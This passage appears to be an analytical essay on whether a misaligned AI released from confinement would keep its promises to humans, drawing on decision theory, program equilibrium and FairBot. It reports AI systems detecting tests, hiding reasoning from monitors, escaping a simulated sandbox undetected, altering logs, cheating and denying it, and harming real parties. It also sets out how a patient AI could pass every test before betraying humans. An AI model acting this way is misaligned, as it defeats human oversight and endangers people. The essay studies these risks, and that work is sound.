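Humans can easily end up in the rock's position. Suppose they examine an AI's code, understand part of it, and estimate a 50 percent chance that it will hand over half the universe. That is worth a quarter of the universe on average, which may be better than they expect from the next AI, so they let this one out. Later, the AI concludes that they would have let it out even if it had been going to cheat, because a treacherous AI would have looked the same to them, so it keeps everything. Any other AI that reasons this way will do the same, so the 50 percent estimate was too high from the start.

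The people who understand the AI best may not be the ones who decide whether to release it, either. Soares expects that some bureaucracy would release it because a competitor was close behind. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence looking back and concluding that "they would've released any old AI".

The values k and b are the chances that humans release a particular AI if it will keep its promise and if it won't. They are not success rates across AIs in general. Suppose humans release 90 percent of the AIs that share their goals and 30 percent of those that don't. This is a useful test, but a misaligned AI may have the same 30 percent chance whether or not it will keep its promise. Its k and b are then both 0.3, so it has no reason to keep it. Soares accepts that people would probably approve aligned AIs more often than misaligned ones, but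 that difference matters to a misaligned AI only if humans would have treated that AI differently had it been going to act differently.

The humans also have to judge what the AI will do after it becomes far more capable. A young AI may make a promise sincerely and be wrong about what it will later want. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest thinking of the mature AI as a different person, and point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. If the young AI's sincerity is a poor guide to what the mature one will do, b may still be close to k even when humans can detect that sincerity perfectly.

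### Why needing a deal doesn't make it safe

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a laboratory that urgently needs a deal with its own AI, because a reckless competitor is two months away from building an AI that would kill everyone and destroy the laboratory's AI too. Both the laboratory and its AI would gain enormously from an agreement. But even if the AI could bind itself, the humans couldn't tell whether it had done so or was lying or mistaken. The AI therefore has no reason to keep its side of the deal, since the humans' decision to release it doesn't depend on whether it will.

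Their used-car salesman shows the same problem from the buyer's side. He charges $8,000 for a car that is worth $10,000 if it works, so buying makes sense if the chance that it works is above 80 percent. Suppose that nine in ten of the cars sold in town work. A buyer who knows nothing about engines can't count on the $9,000 of expected value that this average implies if the salesman can see that he is relying on it. The average comes from cars sold to other people, and the salesman will bring him a broken car and save the good ones for buyers who can check.

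The buyer gains nothing by telling himself that he has no other choice. Humans who expect a worse AI from a competitor may be right to gamble on the one they have, but this gives the AI no reason to keep its side of the deal. If the buyer learned to tell the cars apart, he could avoid sellers who always cheat, and sellers who cheat only when they can get away with it would have to be honest with him. Yudkowsky and Soares think real AIs would mostly be like the opportunistic sellers, so the effect on those sellers could be more important.

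The competitor's AI might also weaken the deal by making it less costly for the first AI to stay in the box. The detection condition assumed that staying there was worth nothing. If it is worth N, the condition becomes

C/(B − N) < 1 − b/k

Suppose the next AI would want some of the same things, so that the first AI could expect 60 percent of its goals to be met without leaving the box. If it got out by promising humans half and kept that promise, it would end up with only 50 percent. It would do better to stay in the box, no matter how well the humans could tell whether it would keep its promise. Soares worries about a related case, in which two AIs from similar projects reach an understanding with each other that leaves humans out.

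### How much the AI will pay

Even humans who can recognise an AI that will give them some of its resources may not be able to tell how much it will give. Suppose they have a 90 percent chance of releasing an AI that will give half, and an 85 percent chance of releasing one that will give a tenth. The AI's expected share is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if it gives half and 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if it gives a tenth, so it gives a tenth. To get half, the humans would have to be more than 1.8 times as likely to release an AI that will give half as one that will give a tenth.

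Soares lists this among the further obstacles to a fair deal. It is a serious one, because humans can presumably detect that an AI will betray them completely more easily than they can detect that it will interpret its promise a little less generously than they intended. So even an AI that keeps its word has reason to deliver the least generous version that the humans wouldn't have distinguished from the one they wanted.

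### Gauthier's threshold

Gauthier's own example in *Morals by Agreement* gives a player 1 for cheating a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual cheating, and 0 for being cheated. With r again as the share of constrained maximizers, p as their chance of cooperating when they meet, and q as the chance that a cheat exploits one of them, they do better if

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. If only a tenth is, p must be more than eleven times q. In Gauthier's example, constrained people cooperate successfully in two thirds of their meetings with each other (p) and are exploited in one fifth of their meetings with cheats (q). There p is about 3.3 times q, which is just enough if half the population is constrained.

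The detection condition is a special case of this. In Gauthier's example, cheating a cooperator brings 2/3 more than mutual cheating does, and mutual cooperation brings 1/3 more, so cooperating means giving up half of what a cheat would gain. If everyone else is constrained, r is 1 and the threshold is 2, which is what the detection condition requires for a promise of half. The threshold rises above 2 as r falls because cheats may exploit a constrained maximizer. The boxed AI doesn't run that risk, since the humans have already done their part when its turn comes. So it should be easier to give the AI a reason to keep its promise than to sustain cooperation among Gauthier's strangers, if humans can read the AI as well as his strangers read each other.

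Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation and found a flaw in the argument that constraint is a rational strategy. Constraint can be defended only for a single rational actor who joins a population of people following simple rules. This limitation may matter little here, because the AI could be such an actor. If the humans have a fixed procedure for deciding which AIs to release, the AI can take k and b as given and choose its best policy. If they adjust the procedure based on how they expect AIs to act, a full analysis has to treat their choice as strategic too.

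Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a similar idea, which they call translucency, to explain why people cooperate. Game theorists usually assume that no one notices when a player switches strategies. But someone who decides to cheat may look guilty, and deception can show in signs as small as wider pupils. In the game of attacking and ignoring, suppose the other side will attack if it notices that a player is about to attack, and will otherwise ignore the player. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of being noticed is below 50 percent.

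A CDT agent can also respond to this danger, since its decision causes the signs that give it away. But the boxed AI may not make its final decision until long after the humans have stopped watching, so they can foresee its conduct in time only if something in its mind already reveals what it will decide.

### Very small promises

A promise of half the universe needs a good deal of skill from the humans, but a very small promise needs hardly any. Suppose there is a probability s that they can read the AI perfectly and will release it only if it is going to pay, and that otherwise they release it whatever it will do. Then k is 1, b is 1 − s, and the promise is worth keeping if

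s > C/B

The AI should hand over a thousandth of its resources if there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that its release depended on doing so. Soares estimates that a single star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of the reachable universe, so by the same reasoning the AI should hand one over unless it is almost certain that its release didn't depend on it. It seems strange that an AI could be that sure the humans weren't tracking its conduct at all.

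Soares thinks the AI could be that sure. It needs only as much evidence as 75 or 80 coin tosses would provide, and it might devote a star's worth of resources to studying how humans think. It could scan their brains, or review how they inspected it and see that they never looked at the part of its mind that mattered. Soares agrees that humans have a better than one in 10²⁴ chance of inspecting the right part. But he argues that success would leave traces, and that in the far more likely case that they failed, the AI would find clear signs of it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise conclude in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that a superintelligence wouldn't pay "even in small quantities" to keep a promise to humans.

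Ryan Greenblatt objected to Soares's essay in a comment on the Alignment Forum. He agrees that decision theory won't get humans a large part of the universe, but he thinks misaligned AIs are fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living humans want. In his view, Soares set out to refute this claim, switched to arguing about half the universe, and came close to conceding the smaller amount when he returned to it.

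By Soares's figure for a star system, even a trillionth of the reachable universe would be about a trillion star systems. If the promise rested on detection alone, the AI would have to think there was at least a one-in-a-trillion chance that the humans had read it correctly. Greenblatt's view doesn't depend on that, because an AI might care about humans very slightly, or someone else might compensate it for sparing them. So even if Soares is right that the AI would know the humans were guessing, Greenblatt could still be right that they would get something, because of the AI's kindness or that outside compensation.

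An AI doesn't have a reason to give up resources to humans just because it would hardly miss them. Yudkowsky argues this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he likens Earth's small share of sunlight to $77 of a billionaire's fortune. The billionaire would hardly notice losing the money, but that doesn't mean he will give it to a stranger who asks. Nor does comparative advantage guarantee that Earth could use its sunlight to make something a superintelligence values more than what the superintelligence could make with the same light. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an indifferent AI would be generous because it would have to give up so little. It has less force against Greenblatt, who thinks the AI may have a positive reason, however weak, to give up those resources.

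As Greenblatt accepts, sparing humans may also require the AI to give up more than the resources they use afterwards. If sparing them delayed the AI's expansion by a year, then by Matolcsi's estimate of the resulting loss, it would be worthwhile only if the AI saw a large enough chance that its release had depended on it, possibly as high as one in a hundred million. That is 10¹⁶ times the chance needed to protect a single star system. An AI willing to leave humans a star after it had won might therefore not take care to keep them alive until then.

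In a later debate in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, several people proposed a kind of insurance in which civilisations that manage to build safe AI pay to rescue those that fail. Soares had argued that the rescuers would struggle to tell civilisations that had failed from ones that never existed. He withdrew this argument after discussing it privately with Matolcsi while they were negotiating a bet. He also conceded that the share of aliens who would help because of such an agreement, rather than on a whim, is not vanishingly small. He still expects anything humans get this way to be strange rather than pleasant.

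The detection condition also applies to these rescuers. One commenter points out that an AI must give up the most to spare humans during its takeover, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant rescuers will do. If its early actions don't depend on whether the rescuers will pay, and they know this, they have no reason to pay for those actions. The commenter suggests that a binding, well-specified commitment from the rescuers might solve this problem.

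### Whether the AI uses what it has since learned

Soares says that the AI could become almost certain that the humans were guessing, but he is describing what it knows after its release. Before release, it might have been much less sure. Suppose it initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that the humans could read it, and promised them a thousandth of its resources. By the earlier formula, the promise was worth keeping, since 1 percent is more than a thousandth. After taking over, it examines the humans and finds that they were guessing.

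An agent that updates on this discovery now puts the chance far below a thousandth, so it breaks the promise. It might seem that a UDT agent would pay, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. But a policy can include exceptions. The AI has three to compare, here valued as shares of everything it could gain:

| Policy | If skilled humans accept the exception | If they refuse it |
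|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Never pay | 99% | 99% |
| Pay unless the humans turn out to have been guessing | 99.999% | 99% |

If skilled humans would release an AI that planned to cheat guessers, the last policy is best. The UDT agent then breaks its promise to guessers, as the updating agent does, so Soares's conclusion holds for both.

But skilled humans might refuse to release an AI that had made this exception. They might be able to verify a simple commitment to pay but not a conditional one, or they might worry that the AI would later wrongly decide that they had been guessing. The AI would then not be freed in the 1 percent of cases where the humans could read it. It would do better to pay everyone, so a UDT agent would keep its promise even to people it knew had been guessing. Soares's agent that is kind to rocks behaves the same way, because other opponents won't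 cooperate with an agent that exploits rocks.

Economists would describe the policy of always paying as optimal *ex ante* but not *ex post*. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that a strategy is optimal *ex ante* if it is best given the agent's uncertainty when choosing it, and *ex post* if it leaves the agent better off than the alternatives would have. Once the AI knows the humans were guessing, it can see that paying them leaves it worse off.

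Two commenters on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* disagree about whether an agent in this position should ignore what it has learned. One says he cares only about the real world and sees no reason to act as if he also cared about worlds that turned out not to exist. The other finds it puzzling that such a person would ever want to bind his later self, who knows strictly more than he does. The first replies that his incentives change, as the hitchhiker's do after the rescue. On his view, an AI that knows the humans were guessing should take everything.

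A UDT agent's answer may also depend on how early a set of beliefs it uses to judge its policies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has asked whether he should go back to what he believed when he first met these arguments, or to a time before he knew what he valued or even knew basic arithmetic. An AI that started from its beliefs on the day of its release might already have known that the humans barely understood it. If it started from earlier beliefs, it might have thought the humans quite likely to understand it well, and so have had reason to keep a much larger promise.

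## Reading the other side's mind: formal results and human limits

If humans could read an AI's mind perfectly, the detection condition would hold for a promise of almost any size. Computer scientists and game theorists have worked out what such reading makes possible by studying games between computer programs that read each other's code before they move.

### Programs that read each other's code

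Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Two people face a prisoner's dilemma played once, and each submits a program to choose their move. Each program reads the other's code and then cooperates or defects. The programs are in equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the earlier game of attacking and ignoring, two copies get 3,000 each. The program attacks anyone who submits different code, leaving them with at most 1,000. So cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once.

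*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) describes Tennenholtz's more general result that programs can sustain any average payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. These payoffs can be very unequal, so reading each other's code makes a deal possible but doesn't ensure that it is fair. In this game, for example, one side could attack two thirds of the time and average about 4,333 while the other always ignores it and averages 1,000.

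The people who submit the programs don't need functional decision theory (FDT) for this. Each person submits a program before the other side's program reads it, so the choice of program causes the other side's response, and a follower of causal decision theory would make the same choice. But the code that acts has to be the code the other side read. An AI that can rewrite itself after its release doesn't meet that requirement, unless humans can tell from its present code what it would become.

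Matching code exactly is also fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that one extra comment in the code, which has no effect on what the program does, is enough to make two such programs defect against each other. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another one and neither program ever finishes.

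### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gets around this with programs that search for proofs. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, which can describe programs because any piece of code can be turned into a number. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

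FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. It therefore defects against a program that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent with this rule.

Löb's theorem, which the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955, holds that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. Surprisingly, this means that Peano arithmetic can prove that a proof of P would be reliable only if it can prove P itself.

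Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and so is B.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true.
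4. Steps 1 to 3 use only facts about the two programs that Peano arithmetic can prove. So it can prove that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "A and B".

Both FairBots can therefore find the proofs they need, and they cooperate. Neither has to simulate the other, so there is no infinite regress. Vladimir Slepnev found the result first, in an unpublished draft.

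The outcome depends on which proof a program looks for. A program might cooperate unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program will defect against each other, even though it sounds friendlier than FairBot. The proof is the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

FairBot responds to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code looks, so it cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages and even with some that use different axioms.

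### PrudentBot and unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, and gains nothing by doing so. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds proofs that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot exploits it by defecting.

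For the second proof, PrudentBot adds an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself.

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
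|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this type can't both cooperate with FairBot and exploit unconditional cooperators if it checks only how its opponent treats it. It also has to check how the opponent treats another program.

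Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with a joke about the common cold. A cold virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost never does, so it is technically cooperating with the host. Nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. They add that if a virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, people might well negotiate with it. By the same argument, an AI need not repay humans who would release it whatever it was going to do.

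These results have limits even as mathematics. No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can punish any feature of a program's code, however harmless. And where several outcomes would be better for both sides than conflict, programs like FairBot still have to bargain over which one to choose, and the theory doesn't include a method for doing so. An AI and humans who could read each other perfectly would still have to settle whether humans got half of the universe or a tenth. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" when they consider whether intelligent agents will therefore cooperate in one-off dilemmas, because their model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and computations that may be intractable.

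### Limited searches and simulations

A real program can't search forever, but it could check every proof up to some maximum length and defect if none worked. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, and two of these programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Checking every candidate is impractical, though, because there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of a thousand binary digits. A practical agent would have to search more selectively. Fortnow's model also takes computing time into account, by reducing a program's payoff the longer it computes.

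Simulation becomes possible again if programs sometimes stop early. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2019) describes a program that cooperates with some small probability, say 1 percent, without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates, the next one out copies it, and so on up to the real players. A program that always attacks gets 5,000 the 1 percent of the time its opponent doesn't look and 1,000 otherwise, an average of 1,040 instead of the 3,000 it would get from mutual cooperation. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

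Programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Simulation works less well with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a three-player game in which Oesterheld's kind of program can't sustain cooperation among all three players. It also proves that simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

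Humans can run an AI's code too, so in one sense they can already simulate it. But they can't easily simulate the situation in which it would break its promise, because that involves a far more capable AI that has already taken over.

### Proofs about software and about a neural network

Programmers can prove some things about ordinary software, such as that a sorting program's output always contains the same items as its input and is in order. "In order" has an exact meaning, and the proof covers every possible list. FairBot is about as simple, since its code contains a single condition.

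A neural network is also a program, and its developers can see every number in it and run it to find out what it does with a particular input. But the claim that it will keep a promise covers years of contact with the outside world and more inputs than anyone could list, and nobody has defined "keeping a promise" in terms of a network's outputs. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people propose running AIs through theorem provers without noticing these problems. They know of no theorem that could be proved about an AI in an unfamiliar environment and would imply that the AI would be good for everyone. They use proof in their models as a stand-in for reasoning in general, and don't expect real AIs to reason by proving theorems.

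The network that humans inspect may also not be the one that has to keep the AI's side of the deal. If the AI retrains itself or builds a successor, a proof about its present weights would have to cover everything it might become. Humans who strictly followed FairBot's rule would find no proof and never open the box, so in practice they would have to accept weaker evidence.

### Internal activity and written reasoning

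Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied such tools to its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the internal readouts behind each conversation in a set of safety audits, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10 for signs that the model thought it was being tested. A score of 6 or higher meant the readouts tied this thought to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43 percent of the conversations, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5.

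This is real progress, since the tools can detect a thought that the model never puts into words. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the thought changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Supporting a deal would be harder still, because the tools would have to reveal what the AI will choose in a situation it has never faced. If the AI hasn't yet worked out what it would do, there may be no decision to find.

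Developers also read the reasoning that models write out before they act. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned about the future of this method. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that oversight depends on were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected.

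According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. An AI that can solve such problems without written working can probably also decide, without writing anything down, whether to keep a promise.

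OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of its internal systems, but their written reasoning had openly revealed this. Written reasoning can therefore still expose what an AI is planning now, but not a plan that it will make only after it has become much more capable.

### Tests on many copies

Humans could put each of 3,000 copies of an AI in a situation where it would profit by breaking a promise, whereas an employer can't interview the same job applicant that many times. If no copy broke its promise, the humans could be 95 percent confident that the AI would do so in fewer than about one in a thousand such situations.

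Repeated tests also catch behaviour that a single test would probably miss. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Someone who watched only one run would have had a 79 percent chance of missing this.

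But humans can apply these figures to real opportunities only if the AI acts the same way in tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability to detect tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

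An AI can consider that it might be in a test without behaving well because of it. Even if it did behave well for that reason, repeated tests could still expose a careless cheat. An AI that broke its promise whenever it forgot to suspect a test, in 4 percent of runs, would have a 98 percent chance of breaking it at least once in 100 independent runs. Humans should worry more about a patient AI. It would pass every test if it resolved to keep every promise until it saw something that nobody could fake, such as its own control of more computing power than humans had ever owned.

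Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so its answers about right and wrong were a poor guide to its conduct. Asking models about their past conduct isn't reliable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most wouldn't admit it.

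Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the July exercise. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Humans deciding whether to release an AI would have to settle the same question, with far more at stake.

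Even an honest test result applies only to the model tested. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as one of its limitations that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

### AI systems as verifiers

Humans might ask another AI to verify that an AI will keep its word. This could work even if they couldn't follow the verifier's reasoning, because the detection condition requires only that their decision depend on what the AI being checked will do. If humans trusted a verifier that could tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers, and released only the AIs it approved, they could give an AI a reason to keep its word without understanding that AI themselves.

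AI verifiers can already handle far more material than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records for cases in which the company's models had reached real systems without permission. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier AI search had missed some of the relevant records, including those of the fourth incident. Both searches looked for past events, which is much easier than predicting what an AI will do.

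AISI has also tested AI monitors that watch other AIs. It asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

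A verifier for deals would have to predict the behaviour of an AI much more capable than the one it examines. A verifier weaker than that AI might be as easy to fool as a person. One of similar ability would itself need to be trustworthy, so humans would face the same problem with a different AI. They could test the verifier on models deliberately trained to break promises, because they would know the right answers, but such models might be easier to recognise than one that became treacherous without such training.

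The boxed AI might offer humans the tools to check it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans couldn't tell whether those tools worked, and that an AI clever enough to design strong safeguards could also make them easy to get around later.

### Handing over power in steps

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* suggests that if two superintelligences jointly built a third to carry out their deal, they could hand power over to it gradually. Humans could likewise free an AI in steps, which would make each temptation to break the deal smaller and let them see how the AI behaved.

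Unlike a simulated test, each step gives the AI a real opportunity to cheat, so it doesn't matter whether the AI can recognise a fake. But humans learn something only if the opportunity tempts the AI. A patient cheat will ignore a trivial opportunity and wait for a better one, and humans could lose a great deal by offering one large enough to tempt it.

Steps would also let humans inspect the AI again as it grew. They could predict how it will behave after one doubling of its capability, check the prediction, and repeat the process six times, instead of predicting at the start how it will behave when it is 128 times as capable. But if each prediction has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, all seven will be right only about 70 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure of the final result, humans would need each prediction to be about 99.3 percent reliable, even as the AI became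 harder to understand at every step. The last step would still depend on a prediction that humans couldn't check until it was too late to stop the AI.

### Whether people who could check a deal would need one

Soares doubts that inspection would ever make deals worthwhile. He thinks anyone who could look at an AI and verify that it would keep a bargain could build an aligned AI instead. He argues that an AI that benefits humans because of a bargain is more complicated than one that benefits them unconditionally, so if humans can't recognise the simpler AI, they can't recognise the more complicated one.

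Soares adds that humans would have to check what the AI had promised as well as whether it would keep that promise. Suppose they wanted half the universe turned into diamonds. The AI would need an exact definition of a diamond, and "four carbon atoms in a tetrahedral pattern" would leave much of that definition unspecified. What people really want is far harder to define than a diamond. By the time humans could confirm that the AI had understood them, they would have solved a large part of the alignment problem.

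The strongest reply is that promise-keeping is a single trait and could be much easier to look for than a full set of human values. *Honorable AI* outlines a plan that relies on this. Developers would find an AI of roughly human ability that kept its promises even in extreme circumstances, and offer it half the universe. In return, the AI would stop all other attempts to build such systems for a thousand years, disturb human life as little as possible, and then leave humans the other half. This avoids much of Soares's objection about diamonds because humans would decide what to do with their half, though the AI would still have to interpret "as little as possible".

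*Honorable AI* argues that among possible minds with human-level ability, reliable promise-keepers are far more common than minds that share human values. Suppose a test correctly passes 90 percent of the AIs that have the trait it looks for and wrongly passes 1 percent of the rest. If the paper is right, such a test would be much more useful for finding promise-keepers than for finding AIs that share human values.

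| Share of AIs with the trait | Chance that an AI which passes the test has it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.009% |

If one in ten AIs keeps its promises and one in a million shares human values, the test is quite good at finding AIs that keep their promises but useless for finding AIs that share human values. These proportions are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

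Checking whether an AI will keep a promise can give it a reason to do so, but can't give it a reason to adopt human values, because an AI that had to give up all its own goals to be released from confinement would gain nothing by leaving. A reliable test could therefore lead some misaligned AIs to keep their promises even if nobody knew how to build an aligned AI.

Soares answers part of this. Humans could keep the misaligned AI switched off unless it produced the code for a new AI that they could verify would spend 99.9 percent of the universe on what humanity wanted and only 0.1 percent on paperclips. If the first AI refused, they could try another. This is still a deal, but the AI performs first and humans check the result before releasing anything. It would be better for humans than trusting a promise, provided they could verify the new AI's values. If they could verify only that an AI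 keeps its word, they would still need the promise.

Soares is therefore probably right about people who could read an AI's mind completely, but he hasn't shown that anyone who can recognise a promise-keeper could also build an aligned AI. His argument is stronger in practice than in principle, because no method tested so far can show that an AI will still keep a promise once it is far more capable.

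Even *Honorable AI* suggests that learning to make such an AI might take a century of work. Its author is confident of finding a person who would keep a promise to aliens, but would first want to read that person's essays on problems like Parfit's hitchhiker. Aliens would find it much harder to pick the right person, and humans choosing among AIs are in the aliens' position.

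## Whether AI systems will come to reason this way

Even if humans learned to predict an AI's conduct well, their predictions would give it a reason to keep its word only if its reasoning responded to them. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and hasn't bound itself takes everything once it is free, however well humans predicted its conduct. Training might produce an AI that reasons differently, or the AI might rewrite itself to do so. It might also come to value keeping promises as an end in itself, and then it wouldn't need an unusual decision theory.

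### What reinforcement learning rewards

Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely. The reward usually depends on what the system does, but in Newcomb's problem it also depends on what somebody predicted the system would do. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out how a standard kind of learner behaves in such cases.

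The learner keeps an estimate of the reward each action brings and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner will take one box, and fills the closed box with that same probability. Taking one box brings 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty. Taking both brings 15 or 5. The average rewards are

one box: 10p

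both boxes: 10p + 5

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever p is, so the learner gradually learns to take both. But its average reward over all its choices is 5 + 5p, which is highest if it always takes one box. It ends up with 5 a round when it could have earned 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be "ratifiable". Each action the learner takes must be the best one available, given that it has that policy. Sometimes the learner never settles. In one old puzzle, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in and is waiting there. If a learner in the man's position always favours the city that looks better, it keeps switching between them, because whichever city it comes to prefer becomes the worse choice.

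A learner in the boxed AI's position would do as badly as it does in Newcomb's problem. If it tries both keeping and breaking its promise, it will come to prefer breaking it, and humans who predict its behavior well will then stop letting it out.

A learner that never tries cheating has no accurate estimate of what cheating would bring, so it can go on taking one box, or keeping promises, indefinitely. This offers little reassurance about a very capable AI, which could work out, without ever having cheated, that cheating would benefit it.

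The result also depends on what the predictor foresees. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem if the predictor gets each individual choice right with some fixed accuracy and the learner can't evade prediction by randomising. Full boxes then turn up more often when the learner takes one box, so it learns to take one. That may be why *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported that simple learners settled on the option with the highest expected reward in Newcomb's problem. Training could teach an AI to take one box or both, depending on whether the predictions track its particular act or only its general tendency.

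Engineers could also build learners that compare whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that works on small Newcomb-like problems but is very different from a language model. The failures that Bell and colleagues found partly motivated this work.

Ordinary training may rarely pose these problems in a pure form. Bell and colleagues give the example of cautious self-driving cars, which other drivers cut off once they learn that the cars are timid. This reputation affects the cars' journeys, but what happens to a car still depends mostly on how it drives. In a training task where nobody predicts the AI or reasons as it does, the main decision theories recommend the same actions, so the reward can't favour one of them. The AI would then get its decision theory from elsewhere, such as its training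 text or the opinions of whoever graded its answers.

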